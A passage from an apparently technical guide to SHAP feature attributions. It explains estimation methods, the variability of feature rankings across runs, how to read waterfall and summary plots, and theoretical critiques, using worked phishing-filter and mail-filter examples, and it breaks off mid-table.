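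Running time used to limit the size of the background. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the SHAP library's running time grows with the number of explained rows multiplied by the number of background rows, while that of newer algorithms grows only with their sum. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes one such algorithm. For each leaf, it records which conditions on the leaf's path each background row meets, counts the rows that share a pattern, and processes each pattern once. With such an algorithm, an analyst can often use the whole training set as background. The SHAP library, by contrast, bases its estimates on at most 100 background rows, according to *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025), so supplying 10,000 may not have the effect the analyst expects.

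### The path-dependent variant

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses no background data. At a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for tree ensembles, use this variant. It is fast, but when the features depend on one another, its value function matches neither of the two defined earlier.

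For example, suppose the phishing data changes so that 90% of emails from unknown senders contain a link and 10% of those from known senders do. Half of all emails still come from unknown senders, and half still contain a link. The base value is now 0.4 under all three methods, and the email with both features still scores 2.

| Method | Value with only the sender known | Value with only the link known | SHAP value of sender | SHAP value of link |
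|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Conditional | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Path-dependent | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.15 |

The tree tests the sender first. If only the sender is known, the path-dependent method weights the link test by the emails from unknown senders, which gives the conditional value. If only the link is known, it weights the sender test by all emails, which gives the interventional value. The resulting SHAP values fall outside the range between the conditional and interventional SHAP values, and they depend on the order of the tests in the tree. More training data does not remove the discrepancy. Interventional TreeSHAP is the safer choice whenever background data are available.

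### Neural networks and conditional values

Deep SHAP computes SHAP values for small components of a neural network and passes them backwards through the layers, combining them into attributions for the inputs. This takes far fewer runs of the network than sampling coalitions, but the combination rule treats nonlinear components as if they were linear, so the result is generally biased. Comparing the attributions with those from a long run of permutation sampling on a few inputs can reveal the bias, but repeating Deep SHAP cannot, because it returns the same numbers every time with a fixed background.

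FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the SHAP values. Each explanation then takes a single pass through that network, which suits services that explain many predictions. The second network makes errors of its own, and Chen and colleagues add that these errors change from one training run to the next.

In conditional SHAP, even the value of a single coalition has to be estimated. Averaging the model's output over rows with the same known values works for two yes/no features but fails for continuous ones, because too few rows match exactly. In Chen and colleagues' example, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall. One can instead include people of similar height, assume the features are normally distributed, or train a generative model to produce the missing features.

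One can also train a model to predict the classifier's score from the known features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional value. One can fit a separate model for each coalition or a single model for all of them. Chen and colleagues consider the single model and the generative model the most promising, but both are hard to check because the true conditional values are unknown outside simple synthetic data. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce the error in estimating these values.

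| Method | Usual value function | What it computes exactly | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | Interventional | SHAP values for the background supplied | Choice of background rows |
| Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP | Interventional | Only the sum of the SHAP values | Sampled coalitions and background rows |
| TreeSHAP with background data | Interventional | SHAP values for the background supplied | Choice of background rows |
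| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Its own | SHAP values for its own value function | Lasting gap from the other two if features are dependent |
| Deep SHAP | Interventional | Only the sum of the SHAP values | Bias and choice of background rows |
| Conditional estimators | Conditional | Nothing, in most applications | Error of the fitted model, plus any sampled coalitions |

For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value can be computed directly as its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The only error comes from estimating the mean.

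### How much repeated runs disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these errors affect the rankings that people read. The researchers used four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 rows, 16 features), Diabetes (392 rows, 8 features), an income dataset from a US census survey (45,960 rows, 8 features) and the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit (45,000 rows, 10 features). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks on each dataset. They explained every test case five times with the same trained model, drawing 100 new background rows each time and allowing KernelSHAP up to 1,024 coalitions. In a separate comparison, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model.

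The size of the attributions barely changed between runs, but the rankings often did. Disagreement was greatest for FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks. Two runs gave different sets of top three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on the income data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The top feature differed in only 4% of comparisons on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes, but in 43% on Give Me Some Credit. For 68% of borrowers in that dataset, the five runs did not all give the same top feature.

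SHAP values can vary between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three feature in common. Credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, with SHAP values between 0.018 and 0.088. This applicant is an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

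The study distinguishes three sources of variation, namely coalition sampling, background sampling and model training, but its experiments separate only training from the other two together. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control which coalitions it drew, so they could not hold coalition sampling fixed. (Retraining generally mattered more than the explainer on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones.)

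Their results still let us partly separate the effects of the background rows and the sampled coalitions. Three of the datasets have at most ten features, so 1,024 coalitions cover every possible one, and the disagreement there probably comes from the background rows. On Diabetes, it fell to roughly zero when every run used the full training set as the background. On German Credit, which has 65,536 possible coalitions, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons under most of the sampling schemes, even though the background no longer varied. This suggests that the remaining disagreement comes from the sampled coalitions.

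More background rows also helped on the large loan dataset, where disagreement on FT-Transformer's top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Summarising the training data by k-means clustering made the runs agree much more, but often on the wrong top three. For the decision tree on the same data, the clustered background gave a different top three from the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random rows.

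These percentages show that 100 background rows, a common choice in the SHAP library's tutorials, can be too few to rank features reliably even when the attributions look stable. They are not error rates for SHAP in general, because the largest come from one type of network, and an exact algorithm would have removed the coalition error for the tree models.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

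The following procedure works for any of the sampling methods. It assumes that the classifier, the output and the population from which the background data is drawn stay the same throughout.

1. **Remove the error you can avoid.** With about ten features or fewer, evaluate every coalition. For trees, use TreeSHAP with background data, and include the whole training set if the software allows it.
2. **Repeat the explanation with new seeds.** Draw a new background each time and run it at least five times, preferably ten. Check that the seed changes the coalitions as well. Then repeat a few runs with one fixed background: whatever variation is left comes from the coalitions.
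3. **Compare features within each run.** If the order of two features changes between runs, treat them as tied. Five runs in the same order are only moderate evidence of a real difference, since two features with equal SHAP values would produce that by chance one time in sixteen. With ten runs the chance is one in 512.
4. **Enlarge the sample that causes the variation.** Use four times as many coalitions or background rows to halve the corresponding error, then repeat the comparison. If the order still changes and the remaining difference is too small to matter, leave the tie in place.
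5. **Report the average and the range.** State the number of runs, coalitions and background rows next to them.

The repeated runs are still useful because their results can be averaged. If each run of interventional SHAP evaluates all coalitions, the mean of five runs with 100 rows each equals the result of one run with all 500. For the applicant with the 94% prediction, it would be accurate to report savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history as tied at the top, because each reached the top three in three of the five runs.

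## Reading the explanation of a single prediction

Software usually shows the SHAP values of a single prediction in a waterfall plot or a force plot. Both show the base value, a signed bar for each feature, and the classifier's score, which is the sum of the base value and the bars. People often mistake the length of a bar for the amount by which the score would change if the feature changed, but the two differ even for the phishing classifier.

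### Waterfall and force plots

A waterfall plot has one row per feature. According to the notebook for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the bottom of the plot starts at the expected score, and each row then moves it up (red) or down (blue). The top row ends at the classifier's score. For the phishing email with an unknown sender and a link, the plot contains these rows, from top to bottom:

| Row | Bar | Runs from | Runs to |
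|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender = 1 | +1.25, red | 0.75 | 2 (the score) |
| Link = 1 | +0.75, red | 0 (the base value) | 0.75 |

The position between the two bars, 0.75, has no meaning of its own. The expected score when only the link is known is 0.5, not 0.75. The plot sorts features by the size of their SHAP values, and each value is already an average over all the orders in which features can become known.

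SHAP shows ten rows by default, and if there are more than ten features, the bottom row combines those with the smallest absolute SHAP values. A classifier with 30 features therefore gets nine rows for single features and one for the sum of the "21 other features". This sum can produce the longest bar in the plot, since 21 values of 0.1 add up to 2.1. Positive and negative values can also cancel, so a short bar doesn't show that the grouped features have small values. Raising the limit on the number of rows shows the grouped features individually.

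A force plot puts the same bars end to end on one horizontal axis. In the colour scheme that RDocumentation describes, red features push the prediction up from the average and blue ones push it down. The red and blue bars meet at the classifier's score. Small contributions may be unlabelled because the plotting function uses a contribution threshold, 0.05 by default.

The function in SHAP also has a link option, which can label a log-odds axis with probabilities. The bars keep their lengths in log-odds, so treating the differences between the new labels as attributions gives wrong numbers. In the phishing example, the bar for the link feature would run from a probability of 0.50 to 0.68 and the bar for the sender from 0.68 to 0.88, which suggests contributions of 0.18 and 0.20. Explaining the probability itself gave attributions of 0.143 for the link and 0.258 for the sender.

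### Sentences the plot supports

A reader of this plot may write: "The average email has log-odds of 0 and this one has 2; SHAP assigns 1.25 of the difference to the unknown sender and 0.75 to the link." The sentence names the output, the comparison and the division, and makes no claim about what would happen if the email were different. These common sentences are wrong:

| Incorrect sentence | Why it is wrong |
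|---|---|
| "Without the link, the score would be 0.75 lower." | It would be 2 lower, since the score for a = 1, b = 0 is 0. |
| "The unknown sender adds 1.25 to the probability of phishing." | The unit is log-odds. In probability, the sender's SHAP value is 0.258. |
| "The classifier relies more on the sender than on links." | The values describe one email and one background. Compared with an email from an unknown sender without a link, the link gets all the credit. |
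| "Links are a sign of phishing." | The values describe the classifier's scores and contain no information about which emails really are phishing. |

The first mistake is the most tempting. Removing the link changes the score by 2, but the link's SHAP value is different because SHAP compares the link with an even mix of emails with and without one. In one of the two orders in which SHAP adds the features, it also makes this comparison before adding the sender.

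### Two emails with surprising values

The difference between SHAP values and actual changes in the score is easier to see in the other three kinds of email. The last two columns of the table show how much the score changes when one feature switches to its other value and the other stays the same.

| Sender (a) | Link (b) | Score | SHAP value of sender | SHAP value of link | Change if a switches | Change if b switches |
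|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1 | +2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.25 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +1 | 0 |

The email with a link from a known sender (a = 0, b = 1) scores −1 with or without the link, yet the link gets +0.25. Revealing the link first raises the expected score from 0 to 0.5, because the sender might still be unknown to the recipient. Revealing that the sender is known then lowers it by 1.5, to −1. Revealing the sender first lowers the expected score from 0 to −1, and the link then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the link's contributions of 0.5 and 0 give 0.25, and the sender's contributions of −1.5 and −1 give −1.25.

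The link's 0.25 is the average of its attributions against each of the four background rows. The attribution is 0 against three of them and 1 against the fourth, an email from an unknown sender without a link. Starting from that row, adding the link before changing the sender creates an email with a = b = 1, which scores 2. The link's credit therefore comes entirely from how the classifier scores emails from unknown senders, and this email's sender is known.

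For an email with no link from an unknown sender (a = 1, b = 0), the SHAP values are +0.75 for the sender and −0.75 for the missing link, so they cancel. If a is revealed first, the expected score rises from 0 to 1, and revealing b then lowers it back to 0. If b is revealed first, the expected score falls from 0 to −0.5, and revealing a then raises it by 0.5. The sender's value is the average of 1 and 0.5, and the missing link's is the average of −1 and −0.5.

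In a waterfall plot, this email has two bars of equal length that point in opposite directions, so the second ends where the first started. A link would add 2 to the email's score and take it over the blocking threshold of 1. Someone reading the plot might wrongly conclude that the email is ordinary, or that a link would add 0.75.

### A theorem about what attributions reveal

These mismatches also occur outside small examples. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether anyone can infer from the attributions alone how a model behaves near an input. They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score stays constant when one feature moves by up to δ, and the alternative that it changes. To find out which way to move a feature, one can instead test "the score rises" against "the score falls".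 The user decides from the attributions, possibly with a coin flip, whether to reject the null hypothesis.

Two numbers measure the quality of such a test. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. Somebody who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. By the theorem, no test based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than this guessing:

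$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy". Linearity means that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the score along a straight line from a reference input to the input in question, also has them under mild conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

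The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Room around the input:** the feature can take every value in an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and some of the background data lie in the part of this interval outside the neighbourhood. A single training example there is enough.
- **A rich class of models:** for whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, can represent such functions.

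The first assumption excludes yes/no features, which have no other values close to 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the phishing classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.

The proof uses the fact that SHAP values also depend on scores far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature t, the background data spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the case to explain has t = 0. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. The following three models behave differently around t = 0 and then fall at different rates beyond t = 0.2:

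| Score up to t = 0.2 | Slope beyond t = 0.2 | Score at t = 0 | Average score | SHAP value at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (rising) | −5.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (constant) | −6.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −t (falling) | −7.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All three have a SHAP value of 1, so a positive value doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the score. Nor does a value of zero show that changing the feature would leave the score unchanged. The models t, 0 and −t, without any bend, all have a score of 0 at t = 0 and an average of 0, so their SHAP values there are all zero, although two of the scores change whenever t does. One can combine any local behaviour with any attribution by choosing the model's slope far from the input, and linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

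Researchers have drawn the conclusions that the theorem rules out. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria did not affect the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions do better on trained networks than the theorem guarantees. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and drew 20 test cases. To find a network's true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 such variants.

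They then tried to predict this behaviour from the attributions in two tasks. For the direction of change, they predicted that raising the feature would raise the output if the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. For sensitivity, they used the attribution's absolute value to predict whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a reference sample. They repeated each test with 40 thresholds and compared the rates of true and false positives.

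SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and LIME, which depend only on the classifier's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better. On the images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method clearly beat guessing.

The direction test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because it would fail on a linear model too. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean, so the SHAP value and the coefficient have opposite signs when the feature is below its mean. A test that infers direction only from the attribution gets it wrong in all those cases. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse in these experiments with a reference input of zeros, which in the tables is the mean of every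 feature, than with the minimum of every feature. No value lies below the minimum, so with that reference a linear model's attributions have the same sign as its coefficients.

The poor result shows that the usual way of reading the sign is unreliable, but SHAP values may still contain information about direction. The sensitivity test is less affected by this flaw, since features with large coefficients tend to have large SHAP values on either side of the mean. SHAP's failure on that test is therefore the more serious finding.

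### How much the worst case matters

The theorem concerns the worst model in a very large class, so a single pair of models with equal attributions and opposite behaviour is enough to prove it. Training might never produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that the proof yields uncountably many pairs of simple models. But an uncountable set can still have negligible probability, so this doesn't settle how often training produces them.

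Their average-case result is a better answer. They consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. If the background has a mean of 0 and its average value of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for at least 28% of the models. These models are too simple for the theorem to apply, so the mismatch doesn't require a rich class. But the 28% figure applies only to this family at this input, and the share could be higher or lower for other families.

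The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they don't satisfy its second assumption, but the sign of a SHAP value can still mislead. Suppose a linear credit model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.5 for every additional $10,000 of income, and the average income is $40,000. An applicant who earns $20,000 gets a SHAP value of +1 for income, even though raising the income would lower the log-odds. Dividing the SHAP value by the applicant's income minus the average recovers the coefficient, unless the applicant earns exactly the average and the value is zero. But this requires knowing that the model is linear, and someone who knows that could read the coefficient directly from the model.

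The objection limits what the theorem shows about ordinary trained classifiers, but it doesn't justify reading a positive SHAP value as "more of this feature means a higher score".

### Asking the classifier directly

To learn what happens when a feature changes, one can change it and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. Draw n values of the feature at random from the range of interest, compute the score for each, and call the classifier sensitive if any score differs from the original one. The test never raises a false alarm. If the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a change of size ε somewhere within a range of length δ is

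$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

The fraction is the share of the range in which the change must be visible: a score that departs by ε at some point can't return to its original value within a distance of ε/L on either side. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it with a probability of 92%. (If the largest change is at the very edge of the range, only one of the two sides counts, and it takes eleven queries to pass 90%.)

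The number of model evaluations needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity of over 90%. That is still fewer than they used for the SHAP estimates in the tables, which combined 100 background samples with 500 sampled coalitions, or about 50,000 filled-in inputs per explanation.

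Querying the phishing classifier directly takes one further run per feature. For the email with a link from a known sender, removing the link leaves the score at −1, which the SHAP value of 0.25 does not show. However, each query tests only the change made, and choosing realistic changes takes care, as the later section on testing for dependence explains.

### Logically irrelevant features

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang criticise SHAP on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

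For the email with a link from a known sender, fixing the sender guarantees the score of −1. The sender is therefore relevant and the link is not, although the link's SHAP value is 0.25. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists several such conflicts in classifiers with yes/no inputs and outputs. An irrelevant feature can even have a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one.

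A mail filter with four yes/no features shows how the ranking can go wrong. The filter delivers every email from inside the company, but delivers an email from outside only if it passes three checks: a known sender, no link and no attachment. All 16 combinations of the features are equally common, and the output is 1 for delivery and 0 for blocking. If an outside email passes all three checks, its origin is irrelevant, because the checks guarantee delivery. Each check is relevant, because failing any one would block the email.

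The base value is 9/16. How much the outside origin changes the expected output depends on how many of the checks are already known:

| Checks already known | Expected output without the origin | Expected output with the origin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a random order, the origin is equally likely to come at each of these four points, so its SHAP value is the average change, −17/64 or about −0.27. The three checks share the rest equally and get 15/64 each, about 0.23. The origin, which is the irrelevant feature, therefore has the largest absolute SHAP value of the four. The values are exact and the features are independent, so neither sampling error nor dependence between features causes this result.

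A relevant feature can also receive a SHAP value of zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a tree with two yes/no features and a numeric output. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature has a SHAP value of zero, even though it alone guarantees the output of 1 and is the only feature that changes the output when changed on its own.

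When all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 3/4. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes average to 0, so the first feature's SHAP value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 1/4.

### The dispute over relevance

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that explanations based on Shapley values will inevitably lead people in high-risk fields to overlook important features. An early objection was that its examples use discrete features and outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), an overview of the debate, responds with two models on continuous features, including one whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. In both, the relevant feature still gets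 an attribution of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 1/2.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP by its record in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, which is fair. Citations show that people find a method useful or convenient, and few of the citing papers could have checked the attributions against a known answer. Other researchers suggest that domain experts should review SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models.

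A stronger defence is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. Relevance is about which features guarantee this prediction, while SHAP values divide the difference between this prediction and the average among the features. The mail filter delivers every inside email but only one in eight outside emails. An outside origin therefore does make delivery less likely if nothing else is known about the email, and −0.27 is a reasonable summary of that. The value isn't an error just because it doesn't measure relevance.

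But anyone who makes this defence accepts the critics' main practical point, that a SHAP value of 0 doesn't mean a feature made no contribution. Létoffé and colleagues trace the "no contribution" reading back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and many readers of SHAP plots still assume it. The tree with two features is a counterexample that can be checked by hand, and its SHAP values are exact.

Relevance also has limitations. It is defined over every combination of feature values, including those that never occur, so a feature can count as relevant because of an impossible input. Relevance also has no degrees. For the phishing email with a = b = 1, if any change of score counts as a different prediction, both features are equally relevant, although switching the sender changes the score by 3 and switching the link changes it by 2.

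### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues don't blame Shapley's formula for these results. They blame the value function, and propose to replace the expected score with

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this function, a feature's attribution is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the mail filter, each check gets 1/3 and the origin gets 0. In the tree, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. The function also works for classes with no numerical order, since it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

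The new values contain less information in other respects. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. Both features get 1/2 for the phishing email and also for the email from an unknown sender without a link, although SHAP gave the second email's features values of opposite sign. A reader learns little from the new values about why a score is high or low.

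They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the calculation is NP-hard even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values take only polynomial time. Their program nuSHAP therefore estimates the values by sampling, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features that "guarantees" the prediction on those inputs may fail on others. (On real data, nuSHAP's rankings differ widely from SHAP's, as a later section describes.)

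A milder change keeps the averaging but replaces the classifier's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary SHAP software can then explain this new output. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them. The standard SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version for none. The change doesn't help explain why the mail filter delivered an email, because the filter already outputs 1 for delivery and 0 for the other decision. The origin's attribution is therefore still −17/64.

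*Shapley Revisited* (2025) is mainly about measures of how much each entry in a database contributes to a query's answer. It also accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks and proposes other Shapley-based measures as possible replacements. Like Létoffé and colleagues, it keeps Shapley's way of dividing a total but changes the function that assigns a value to each set of features.

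## Reading summary plots and global rankings

Explaining every email in a dataset produces a table of SHAP values with one row per email and one column per feature. A summary plot shows every value in the table. A global ranking reduces each column to one number, usually the mean absolute SHAP, which is the average of the feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. Both can make a feature look unimportant when the classifier depends on it.

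### The beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot has one horizontal strip per feature. The notebook for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* describes these elements:

| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| One dot | One feature's SHAP value for one case |
| Horizontal position | The SHAP value, in units of the explained output |
| Colour | The feature's own value, from blue (low) to red (high) |
| Pile of dots | Many cases with about the same SHAP value |
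| Order of the strips | Mean absolute SHAP, with the largest at the top |

The summary plot shows ten features by default. In the notebook's example, an XGBoost model uses census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s. Age is at the top and young people's blue dots are on the left, so being young lowers the model's score.

For the phishing classifier, the SHAP values from the previous section become these dots:

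| Email | Sender's dot | Link's dot |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender, link | 1.25, red | 0.75, red |
| Unknown sender, no link | 0.75, red | −0.75, blue |
| Known sender, link | −1.25, blue | 0.25, red |
| Known sender, no link | −0.75, blue | −0.25, blue |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With 100 emails of each kind, the sender's strip has four piles of 100 dots each and appears above the link's strip. Positive and negative values cancel in the signed means, so they can't be used to rank the features. The usual ranking therefore averages absolute values.

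The sender's red dots all represent the same feature value, a = 1, but they form two piles 0.5 apart. If a classifier has no interactions, a feature's interventional SHAP value depends only on that feature's own value, so all emails with a = 1 would have their dots in the same place. The gap therefore shows that the sender interacts with another feature. The strip does not show which one, because nothing connects the dots that belong to the same email.

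Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, separate the interactions with a second set of numbers. The SHAP interaction value of features i and j is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much more the two features change the expected score together than they do separately. The 2 in the denominator gives each feature half of this. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect. For the email with a = b = 1, this gives the same split as the hand calculation, with main effects of 1 and 0.5 and an interaction value of 0.25. Across all four kinds of email, the sender's main effect is either 1 or −1, so the two red piles merge into one.

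Lundberg and colleagues made a summary plot for a model of the risk of death, trained on 14,407 Americans whom a health survey had examined in the early 1970s. Age ranked first and sex second. Being a man raised the predicted log hazard, the logarithm of the death rate relative to a baseline, by about 0.6, about as much as seven more years of age. But the dots for each sex were spread out, so the difference between men and women varied from person to person. Based on the interaction values between age and sex, it was largest around age 60.

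Spread is reliable evidence of an interaction only when the SHAP values are interventional. For example, a classifier with the score a + b has no interaction. But on the dependent data from the section on computing SHAP values, where 90% of emails from unknown senders contain a link, conditional SHAP gives an unknown sender 0.5 if the email contains a link and 0.9 if it doesn't. The path-dependent variant can produce the same kind of spread, and the program that Lundberg and colleagues describe uses it by default, so some of the variation in such plots may come from dependence between features.

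Colour is also a poor way to show how the score changes with a feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of a score that contains cos(2πx), where x is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The SHAP value of x then equals cos(2πx), so it peaks at 1 when x is −1, 0 or 1. Blue, purple and red dots all sit at the right-hand edge of the strip, and the wave is impossible to recognise. *InstaSHAP* also criticises the colour scale, because red and blue suggest positive and negative effects but here only mean high and low feature values.

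### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature at a time, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. It would make the wave in the example above easy to see. In the notebook for SHAP's *scatter plot* function, a grey histogram along the bottom of the plot shows where there are few data. According to the function's reference page, grey ticks on the vertical axis mark cases where the feature's value is missing.

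Vertical spread at one feature value means the same as spread among dots of one colour in a beeswarm plot. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, and colouring the dots by age made this visible. SHAP can automatically colour the dots by the feature it estimates to interact most strongly with the one on the horizontal axis.

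For the sender in the phishing example, the plot has two dots at a = 1 and two at a = 0. When the dots are coloured by link, the red dot (link) is above the blue one (no link) at a = 1 (1.25 against 0.75) and below it at a = 0 (−1.25 against −0.75). Both emails at a = 0 come from a known sender and score −1, so the lower red dot does not mean that the link lowers the score. The vertical axis shows only the sender's share of the score, and the link's own SHAP value makes up the difference.

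SHAP's notebook on the income data misreads a plot of the SHAP values for age. Among 20-year-olds, these values are lower for highly educated people than for those with little education, and the notebook concludes that the highly educated people are less likely to earn over $50,000. But education has its own SHAP value, which could offset or reverse the difference, so a claim about earnings requires comparing the predictions themselves.

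### Bar and violin plots

The bar plot shows only the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature, so it doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the score. A bar of length 0.5 could mean that the feature moves every score by 0.5, or that it moves one score in ten by 5 and leaves the others unchanged.

Drawing separate bars for subgroups can recover some of this detail. The notebook for SHAP's *bar plot* does this for men and women. SHAP can also find subgroups automatically by fitting a decision tree that separates cases with different SHAP values. In the income data, the first split was between people with low and high capital gains.

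In the phishing example, the link's bar is 0.75 for emails from unknown senders and 0.25 for emails from known senders. Splitting the bars by sender doesn't change the background data, so the 0.25 doesn't measure the link's effect among emails from known senders. If the background contained only those emails, the link's bar for that group would be zero.

A violin plot replaces the dots of a beeswarm plot with a shape whose width shows how many cases have a given SHAP value. According to the notebook for SHAP's *violin summary plot*, the plain version doesn't show feature values. The layered version adds them as colours but doesn't draw outliers as separate points, so it is a bad choice for finding rare effects. A feature's importance depends on how far the shape extends to either side of zero. The notebook's suggestion that width gives an idea of relative importance is misleading, because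 a violin is often widest close to zero, where the feature makes little difference.

| Plot | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Beeswarm | Which dots belong to the same case, and the shape of complicated effects |
| Dependence | The SHAP values of all other features |
| Bar | Direction, spread and how often an effect occurs |
| Violin | Single cases, and feature values in the plain version |

### Rare features with large effects

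Mean absolute SHAP combines the size of an effect with how often it occurs. Suppose a larger phishing classifier adds 4 to the log-odds if an email has a program attached, as 1% of emails do. It adds 0.4 if the greeting leaves out the recipient's name, as half do. Neither feature interacts with any other. For an email that otherwise has log-odds of −2, the attachment raises the probability of phishing from 12% to 88%, and the greeting raises it only to 17%.

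A yes/no feature that adds c and is present in a share p of the emails has an interventional SHAP value of c(1 − p) when it is present and −cp when it is absent. Its mean absolute SHAP is therefore 2cp(1 − p), which is 0.08 for the attachment and 0.20 for the greeting. The attachment ranks below the greeting, even though the attachment can decide a case on its own and the greeting hardly matters in any.

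Other ways of summarising the same SHAP values give different rankings:

| Summary of the absolute SHAP values, unless stated otherwise | Attachment | Greeting |
|---|---|---|
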